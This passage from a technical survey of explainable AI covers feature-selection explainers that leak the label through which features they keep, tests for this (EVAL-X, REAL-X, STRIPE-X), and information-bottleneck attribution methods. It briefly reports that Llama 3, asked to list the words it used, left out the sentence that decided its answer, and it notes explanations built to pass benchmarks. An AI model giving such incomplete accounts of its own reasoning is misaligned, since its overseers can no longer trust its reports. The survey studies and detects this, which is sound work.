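Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers subtler leaks. Let v be the set of kept features and a their values. An explanation encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

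p(Y | X_v = a, the selector chose v) ≠ p(Y | X_v = a)

Encoding requires that the kept values do not determine which features the selector chose, and that the choice provides information about Y beyond what the values provide. A selector that picks between two features according to irrelevant noise does not encode, even though the values don't reveal its choice.

In the simplest example, the choice of feature encodes the label. A method explains pneumonia diagnoses by listing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. In another example, a reviewer writes that they had a terrible day and that the film was "not great". The selector bases its choice on "not great" but keeps "terrible", because that word alone is a stronger sign of a bad review.

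The third example, which Puli and colleagues take from Jethani and colleagues, involves troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging helps predict whether the patient will die. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that lists only the relevant image leaves out the troponin result that determined which image was relevant.

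Ellinson and colleagues call a feature like this a switch, meaning that only the range its value falls in matters. They proved that joint training rewards leaving it out. In the café example, profit depends on different drinks above and below 20°C. If 70% of days are colder than that, the selector can drop the temperature on every cold day, and the predictor can infer from its absence that the day is cold. The predictions stay the same with fewer features kept, so the temperature can be missing from 70% of the explanations. Training doesn't always find this solution, and other codes may hide the switch even more often.

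Each dataset in their experiments had eleven Gaussian features. The sign of the last one, the switch, determined which of two formulas produced the label, so a code could leave the switch out half the time. Over 20 runs on each of three datasets, INVASE identified the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, close to the predicted rate. Hide&Seek, which fills dropped positions with random draws, had a median of 100%. The switch accounted for nearly all of the relevant features INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues added it by hand to the explanations that lacked it, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

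### Predicting the answer from the mask alone

The quickest check is to train a classifier to predict Y from the zeros and ones of the mask, without the feature values, and test it on new inputs. If its cross-entropy is below H(Y), the mask carries information about the answer and fails the check. With only a few classes, the amount of information is small enough to estimate reliably. A global mask always passes, while a code that gives each digit its own pixel fails.

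This check misses leaks that appear only when the mask is combined with the values of the kept features. Puli and colleagues construct an example from three fair coin flips, a, b and c. When c is 1, Y equals a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, Y equals b 90% of the time. The selector keeps a if c is 1 and b otherwise. The mask reveals c, but c alone doesn't help predict Y, so the classifier does no better than chance. Yet when a is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.7, and it rises to 0.9 once we also know that the selector kept a.

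The check can also raise a false alarm. In the second row of the table of four bits, a missing X2 means that X1 is 0, so Y must be 0. The mask alone therefore provides 0.311 bits about Y, although the explanation does not encode. A mask that fails this check needs a closer look before anyone rejects it.

### Scoring the mask with a separate predictor

The next check replaces the predictor that was trained with the selector. EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains a new predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about Y, so the predictor has to learn from the feature values. It then predicts Y from the features the selector keeps. If it were trained on the selector's own masks, it could also learn to predict Y from which features were kept.

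Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains its selector against a predictor trained on random masks from the start. They compared it with BASE-X, which uses the same training technique but trains the selector and predictor together. On MNIST, they ran each method at the sparsest setting that kept its accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a network that sees the whole image.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
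|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what a network would get by answering "1" every time. The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. About half the images showed each. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

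A low score can also mean that the evaluator was never trained on such a sparse input. A random mask over 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them, and the chance that it keeps one or none is about 10⁻²³³. L2X's drop to 11.4% may therefore reflect unfamiliar inputs as well as a choice of pixels that encodes the answer. Jethani and colleagues tested for such errors on data with eleven features by training 2,048 predictors, one for every possible subset. Compared with these predictors, EVAL-X's AUROC scores (a measure of ranking accuracy from 0 to 1) were too low by 0.001 to 0.027. These errors reversed the order of L2X and INVASE on one dataset, and they could be larger with hundreds of features.

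Puli and colleagues propose reducing this problem by training the evaluator on masks that the explanation method produces, but pairing each mask with an unrelated input chosen at random. The masks have realistic sizes and shapes, but their patterns are no longer linked to the label.

Errors in the evaluator can also hide a leak. In an example by Puli and colleagues, the evaluator wrongly predicts 1 when given only one particular noise feature, and 0 when given only another. A selector that has the label can always pick the noise feature that produces the right prediction, so its explanations get a perfect score.

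Even an accurate evaluator can give misleading results if the score is the share of correct answers, because a word that moves the odds only slightly past 50:50 still produces a correct answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes film-review explanations designed to encode the label the model had already predicted. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, they reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X and passed as genuine. Cross-entropy is a better score because it penalises weak evidence. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy but not the best possible cross-entropy.

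### Why a feature limit weakens the second check

Puli and colleagues proved that only explanations that do not encode can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score, measured by log-probability. But a short explanation often cannot reach that score, and below it EVAL-X may rank an explanation that encodes above one that does not. With the three coins and a limit of one feature, the selector that hides c scores −0.44 nats, the highest score possible under that limit. Always keeping a, which does not encode, scores −0.61. The guarantee therefore fails when a budget or sparsity penalty forces the explanation to leave out useful features.

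The paper's own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. A classifier guesses from the kept values whether the selector chose v, first without the label and then with it. If the label improves the guess, the choice contains information about Y beyond the values. The penalty is that information multiplied by a weight, which is 20 in the paper's experiments.

They tested it on pictures made of four patches, two showing a colour and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animal patches determined the label. Scores are in nats, and higher is better.

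| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal it points to | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A colour patch whose position gives the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the full prediction | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal the colour points to | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding explanations above the non-encoding fixed patch, but STRIPE-X ranks all three below it. When limited to one patch, REAL-X produced the explanation in the last row for every picture. It had always kept the switch in the synthetic tests of Jethani and colleagues, where the penalty allowed enough features to include it. Separate training prevents the predictor from learning a code, but a tight limit on the number of kept features can still make the selector leave out the feature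 that determined its choice.

An explanation that does not encode never scores below −H(Y), which is −0.69 nats for two equally common classes. A STRIPE-X score below that bound therefore proves encoding if the estimates are accurate, but an explanation that encodes can also score above it. With a weight of 20, the test detects only leaks of more than about 0.035 nats. A larger weight would detect smaller leaks, but Puli and colleagues warn that it also magnifies errors in the estimate.

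They also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to a film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They prompted the model to list every word it had looked at. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which showed which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

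### Changing how dropped positions are filled

The last check keeps the masks but changes what fills the empty positions. If the method used zeros, they are replaced with random draws from each feature's own distribution, and any marker of what was dropped is removed. The kept values are unchanged, so a collapse in accuracy suggests that the predictor relied on the pattern of kept features. It could also mean that the predictor cannot handle the new inputs. Retraining the predictor on the refilled inputs, with the masks frozen, and testing it again can distinguish between these explanations.

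Random draws don't completely hide the pattern. If a chart gives a height of 190 cm and a weight of 40 kg, one of the two is probably a replacement. Ellinson and colleagues looked for such leaks by raising the correlation between all pairs of features to as much as 0.9. Hide&Seek still identified the switch for at least 99.4% of inputs, though they ran each setting only once per dataset. They also tried knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations in the data. These did no better, and on one of six datasets the share of relevant features found fell from 98% to 89%.

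A hard mask can leak the answer when the selector chooses features by their values, even if each replacement is drawn from its distribution given the kept features. Ellinson and colleagues argue that such replacements make leakage impossible in theory, because the refilled input then looks like an ordinary one. This is true for a fixed mask. But suppose the input includes eleven fair coins that have nothing to do with Y, which is 0 or 1, and the selector keeps every coin that matches Y. The rest are redrawn as fair coins, which is the distribution the argument requires, since the coins are independent. Half of the redrawn coins match Y by chance, so each coin in the refilled input agrees with Y three quarters of the time, and a majority vote gives the right answer 97% of the time.

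Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that knockoffs lose their guarantee when the mask depends on the input, and the same objection applies here. The code keeps five or six coins on average. A sparsity penalty would reject it if the values of two features were enough to determine Y, but might not if twenty were needed. An accurate predictor trained on random masks would expose the code, because it learns that the coins carry no information about Y.

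## Measuring the information with added noise or entropy estimates

A count penalises features wrongly when they overlap, differ in scale or matter only in part. The alternative is to estimate the information itself. Some methods add noise of a known strength, which makes the information finite, and compute a bound on how much gets through. Others estimate entropy from the distances between encoded samples. Most of the noise methods still sum the information feature by feature, so they correct for scale and partly kept features but not for overlap.

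### Noise in a hidden layer

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, explain a trained image classifier without changing its weights. They choose a hidden layer and blend each activation r with noise:

z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε is Gaussian, with the activation's mean μ and standard deviation σ across the dataset. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. For each image, gradient descent finds the mask entries λ that minimise the cross-entropy for the image's class plus β times the information.

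The information bound is the one Alemi and colleagues used, with a Gaussian prior that has the activation's own mean and variance. The blended activation is also Gaussian once r is known, so the divergence has a closed form. If t is the number of standard deviations between r and its mean, the divergence in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²t²)/2 − ½] / ln 2

At λ = 0.5, an activation at its mean adds 0.46 bits and an activation three standard deviations away adds 2.08 bits, so keeping unusual activations is penalized more. The table compares the formula's average over a Gaussian activation with the true mutual information.

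| Mask entry λ | Bound (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.19 | 3.18 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

An L1 penalty is nearly the same for an entry of 0.9 as for one of 0.99, although the second lets through twice as much information. The bound is close to the true value throughout. The gap is largest in the middle of the range, because blending reduces the variance of the activation while the prior keeps the full variance.

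The bound is much looser for a whole layer, because the prior treats all activations as independent. Two copies of one activation, each blended half and half with separate noise, together carry 0.79 bits, but their bounds add up to 1.28 bits. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 400,000 activations at the chosen depth, Schulz and colleagues report an average bound of 0.098 bits per activation at their preferred β. The total is about 39,000 bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits.

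The scale of these figures is also doubtful. Before optimisation, every λ is 0.993. The formula then gives an average of 5.0 nats (7.2 bits), but the reported value is 2.5. The published figures are therefore more reliable for comparing settings than for measuring amounts of information.

Changing β affects the ranking of image regions much less than the measured amounts of information. When β rose a hundredfold, the reported information in ResNet-50 fell from 0.248 to 0.019 per activation, but the share of top-scoring pixels inside a box drawn around the object stayed between 0.57 and 0.62. The best earlier method in the comparison reached a share of 0.47.

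### What a score of zero guarantees

The bound is never below the true information, whatever the distribution of the activations, because a wrong prior can only make the bound too high. So if the bound is zero for a region, the later layers receive only noise from there. If the network still predicts the right class, it does not need that region.

However, the guarantee requires a score of exactly zero, and the masks of Schulz and colleagues never reach zero because they come from a sigmoid. Their abstract extends the guarantee to scores "close to zero", but small amounts of information can add up over hundreds of channels. Setting λ to zero throughout the region and running the network again shows whether the guarantee holds for a particular image.

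An unnecessary region can also affect the original prediction. If a photograph shows two dogs, the mask can drop either one, although the network may have responded to both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use an area scored zero when there is no noise.

The guarantee applies to positions in the hidden layer, not to pixels. Each activation there responds to a patch of the image, so a pixel in a zero-scored area can still influence neighboring activations. The heatmap a reader sees is the hidden layer's map stretched to the size of the image.

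Finally, the optimisation uses the correct label as the class to preserve. With these masks, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%, because the masks suppressed evidence for other classes. For an image the network originally misclassified, such a mask shows what would support the correct answer rather than what led to the mistake. Schulz and colleagues also trained a network to predict the mask from the activations, without the label. At the same β, accuracy with those masks was 66.0%.

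### Moving the noise to the input

Stretching a hidden layer's map to the input's size blurs it. An earlier layer gives a sharper map, but its activations fit the Gaussian prior less well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of this poorer fit with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moved towards the input, the overestimate of the information grew, the optimisation added more noise, and the broom faded from the map.

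Their method, InputIBA, first finds a mask in a deep layer, as before. It then trains a noisy mask on the input to match the first mask's effect on the deep layer, using a second network trained to distinguish the two effects. The result becomes the prior for a final input mask. The method also works for networks whose layers have no spatial map, such as a recurrent network that classifies film reviews.

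Under the new prior, the penalty measures only the information beyond what the second step already let through. For example, a pixel one standard deviation from its mean, with a final mask entry of 0.9, adds 3.19 bits under the earlier Gaussian prior. With the new prior, it adds only 0.57 bits if the second step also gave it an entry of 0.9, and nothing if the second step gave it an entry of 1. Zhang and colleagues limit their analysis to the neighbourhood of one input. Their prior depends on the image, but the bound on I(X;Z) requires the same prior for every image, so their scores do not bound the information in the usual sense.

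In 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, a different team from the one behind L2X, avoided the Gaussian assumption about pixels. They add Gaussian noise to each pixel and use a known identity that links information to the difficulty of removing noise:

I(X;Z) = ½ ∫ mmse(γ′) dγ′, from 0 to γ

Here γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and mmse is the smallest average squared error possible when restoring the image. The result is in nats. A denoising network estimates the error, so the estimate can account for the similarity between neighbouring pixels, which the earlier formulas leave out.

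However, this integral is only used to score the finished mask. During training, the penalty is the average of log γ over the pixels. This penalty does not always track mutual information, although Chen and colleagues describe minimising the signal-to-noise ratio as equivalent to minimising mutual information. Two independent Gaussian pixels that both have a ratio of 1 carry 1 bit together, and their average log ratio is zero. If the ratios are 100 and 0.01, the average is still zero, but the pixels carry 3.34 bits.

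The scores also leave out all the information available at ratios γ below 1, because the method's formula integrates over log γ starting from zero. For a single Gaussian pixel, this omits half a bit.

The main test in *Diffusion Models for Attribution* counts how many pixel values the classifier VGG-16 needs to reach 90% confidence. For each of 1,000 photographs, Chen and colleagues started from pure noise and restored the highest-scoring values until the classifier reached that level. Their method needed 2.5% of the values, InputIBA 13.2% and the method of Schulz and colleagues 16.5%. They call this share the "minimum necessary information", but it counts a plain background pixel the same as one from a detailed texture. The three methods were much closer, at 51%, 47% and 49%, on a test of how many of the top-scoring pixels lay on the object.

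### A noisy channel for each feature

The methods so far explain one input at a time. The Distributed Information Bottleneck of Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, instead trains a predictor that receives every feature through its own noisy channel. A small network turns each feature Xᵢ into the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the predictor receives a random draw Uᵢ from it. The loss is

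E[−log q(Y|U)] + β Σ E[D(p(uᵢ|Xᵢ)‖r(uᵢ))]

where Y is the true label or value, U is the set of all the draws, and r is a standard Gaussian. The user does not have to choose a noise level, because the small network can stretch or shrink a feature before the noise comes in. The feature's original unit therefore makes no difference to the smallest achievable loss.

Each channel receives only its own feature, so it cannot pass on an answer worked out from the other features. This rules out the leakage that an instance-wise selector allows. But the penalty adds up the information in each channel separately, so it counts the information shared by temperature and apparent temperature twice.

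A channel can also merge values that a mask would have to keep apart. A feature with four equally likely values carries 2 bits. With 1 bit, the channel can merge the first two values into one and the last two into another. It can also make some values only partly distinguishable.

Murphy and Bassett applied this to records of a bicycle rental scheme, predicting the number of rentals from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With 2 bits in total, the model separated commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and used most of the remaining information to distinguish hot from cold. With 4 bits, it also separated morning from evening commutes and working days from days off. With 8 and 16 bits, it used nearly all the information about the hour, distinguished temperatures more finely and separated winter from the warmer seasons.

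To estimate roughly how the bits could add up, suppose that the groups have sharp boundaries, with two hours for each commute, six for the night and 14 for the rest, and that five days in seven are working days.

| Budget | Hour | Working day | Left for temperature and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 bits | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

The full hour carries log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, so a hard mask could not keep it within either budget. With 2 bits, a mask could keep the season or the working-day flag but would have to drop the hour, the most useful feature.

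A single training run covers all the budgets because β rises gradually from almost nothing until no information gets through. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023) applies this method to a logic circuit with ten binary inputs. A search over masks would have to try up to 1,024 subsets of those inputs, while the Distributed Information Bottleneck needed one sweep. In an earlier study, *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022), Murphy and Bassett found that even inputs to the same exclusive-or gate can lose information at different rates. An input with low information early in a sweep may therefore still play a part.

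The allocation shows which distinctions the model receives, but not how it uses them. Murphy and Bassett warn against overinterpreting it, since it does not show how the prediction would change if the temperature rose. It also describes the data as a whole, so a doctor would learn which measurements matter in general, but not which ones mattered for a particular patient.

### SMILE's entropy estimate

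SMILE, a diagnostic network by Yang and colleagues, keeps a fixed number of features. Its training loss is the cross-entropy plus β times an estimate of I(X;Z) for each type of data. They justify the second term by comparing two masks of the same size that differ in how tightly the data points are packed, but that difference depends on the units of measurement.

The estimator does not remove this difficulty. It first passes the full input and the masked input through the same encoder, a network that turns each into a vector. For each version it then compares all N patients in pairs. If the vectors of two patients are a distance d apart, their similarity is

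exp(−d² / 2w²)

where w is a chosen width. The similarities form a table with N rows and N columns. Dividing the table by N gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in a formula for Rényi entropy:

H(A) = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues and α is a setting other than 1. If all patients are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they are all far apart, the eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is log₂ N. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a joint entropy. The information estimate is the sum of the two tables' entropies minus this joint entropy. It can account for overlap between features, unlike a feature-by-feature sum, because a copied feature makes distances longer but adds no new direction in which patients can differ.

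The estimate depends heavily on w. For two patients with α = 2 and a mask that keeps everything, the estimate is 0.28 bits if their vectors are one width apart. Dividing both vectors by ten brings it below 0.0001 bits, and multiplying them by ten raises it to almost 1 bit. The true mutual information is the same in all three cases. During training, the encoder can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its output, and the classifier can undo the shrinking.

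Setting w to the typical distance between patients would prevent this, but if each candidate mask had its own width, a tightly packed pair of features would score the same as a widely spread pair of the same shape. The example Yang and colleagues use to justify the term depends on the score distinguishing those two pairs. For blood readings, a better solution is to divide each reading by its measurement error before training and to fix the scale of the encoder's output.

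The second weakness is that the encoder can lose information. Mutual information stays the same under a smooth, reversible transformation, and Yang and colleagues assume that their encoders lose nothing. But their encoder for gene activity reduces 1,000 numbers to 500, sets negative results to zero and randomly drops half the outputs during training. Another reduces a brain scan of about 2.1 million values to 64. Even a perfect estimate from these encodings would be only a lower bound on the compression term, and training can lower that estimate by making the encoder discard more information, without changing the mask. Yang and colleagues call their assumption "over-optimistic" and leave estimation without it as an open problem.

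The batch size also limits the estimate. Training on the COVID-19 data uses batches of eight patients, so an estimate from one batch cannot exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while twenty readings with 1,024 levels each can carry 200 bits. The weight on the clinical readings is 0.01, so their information term can change the loss by at most 0.03.

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for compression. They derive a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the square root of the compression term divided by the number of patients. The compression term is infinite for masks that pass on continuous readings unaltered, so the bound doesn't limit the gap for those masks.

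Their ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of the method, tests the learned selection by comparing it with random masks on every type of data. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for glaucoma, where it shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Task | Learned masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 85.1 | 67.1 |
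| COVID-19 severity | 92.4 | 80.3 |
| Glaucoma grade | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Depression | 67.4 | 63.9 |

Learned selection helps. For COVID-19, removing the lung scans cut accuracy to 66.8%, and removing the clinical readings cut it to 68.9%. Both are below the 73.1% achieved by predicting a mild course for every patient, so these reduced versions are poor baselines.

The study has no run with β set to zero and the same feature budget, so it doesn't show how much of SMILE's accuracy comes from the information term and how much from its architecture and choice of features. The selector and predictor also train together, so high accuracy shouldn't be treated as evidence of a good explanation until the masks have passed the leakage tests.

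### Image-text models

The CLIP model scores how well a caption fits an image by comparing their encodings. M2IB (2023) explains these scores by adding noise as Schulz and colleagues do, but replaces the relevance term with the similarity of the two encodings. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that M2IB's results change from run to run, depend on β and can never be negative. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

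They multiply all the activations in a layer by a single number λ, let the noise shrink to zero, and raise λ from 0 to 1. Each activation's score is its contribution to the change in similarity as λ rises, and it can be negative. This is integrated gradients, an established method, applied to a hidden layer. The scores are in units of similarity, not bits, and they do not measure information, because without noise every λ above zero lets all the information through.

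The method of Zhu and colleagues does not measure the information, but its explanations were no worse than M2IB's on their tests. Keeping only the highest-scoring parts of the image reduced the match score by 0.94, 0.90 and 1.45 on three datasets, compared with 1.12, 1.16 and 1.47 for M2IB. The advantage was much larger for captions, with a reduction of 0.27 compared with 1.71 in one example. The method was also faster, processing 1.6 to 2.4 images a second, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for M2IB.

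A mismatched caption causes a different problem. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that the usual objective rewards any statistical link between image and text, including accidental ones, so it highlights something even when the caption has nothing to do with the image. Their method estimates how reliable each pair is, then fits unreliable pairs less strictly and adds more noise to them. The same mask entry then stands for different amounts of information in different images, so comparing their masks also requires their noise levels. For a Gaussian activation of variance 1 and an entry of 0.5, doubling the noise's standard deviation reduces the information from 0.5 bits to 0.16.

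Some recent methods are named after the information bottleneck but measure something else. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) trains classifiers to concentrate their sensitivity in one part of the image. The training uses a kernel measure of dependence for the foreground and a variance for the background. Shu states that the name refers to this design, not to an estimate of the bottleneck's terms. Accuracy rose in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but training took about 2.4 times as long.

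### Cost, choice of noise and agreement with sparse masks

The table compares what each method penalises, what sets its scale and how much work it takes.

| Method | What the penalty measures | What sets the scale | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | Upper bound, summed over activations | Each activation's own variance | 10 steps on 10 noisy copies of each image |
| Zhang and colleagues | Information beyond an image-specific prior | The deep layer's mask | 10 steps, 20 rounds of adversarial training and 60 steps for each image |
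| Chen and colleagues | Average log signal-to-noise ratio | The pixel scale | Training a mask network and a denoiser |
| Murphy and Bassett | Upper bound, summed over features | A learned encoder for each feature | One run for the whole dataset, from minutes to two hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Estimate between encoded inputs | Kernel width and encoder | Training the selectors, encoders and classifier together |

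When the added noise is matched to an activation's own variance, the unit of measurement doesn't matter, but an activation that hardly varies gets the same penalty as one that varies widely. Bins scaled to each feature's range have the same drawback. For clinical readings, noise matched to the measurement error avoids this problem.

Only Murphy and Bassett compared their channels with a sparse method on the same data. They used LassoNet, a neural network that drops whole features through an L1 penalty. On the bicycle data, the Distributed Information Bottleneck reached most of its final accuracy with a few bits, mostly about the hour, while LassoNet improved only after it had included several whole features. With ample information, the typical prediction error was 38 rentals for the channels and 46 for LassoNet. The channels also did better on wine quality and on two sets of hospital records,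 but LassoNet did better on a large web-search dataset with 136 features.

These results do not isolate the effect of the penalty because they compare the accuracy of two predictors with different architectures. Murphy and Bassett plot the order in which each method admits features but do not measure how closely the two orders agree. A practitioner can easily test whether measuring the bits improves the choice of features by ranking the features by the bits each channel receives, keeping the top k as a hard mask and retraining the predictor. If that mask is as accurate as one of the same size from a sparsity penalty, the measurement has not improved the choice, although it may still show which distinctions within a feature matter.
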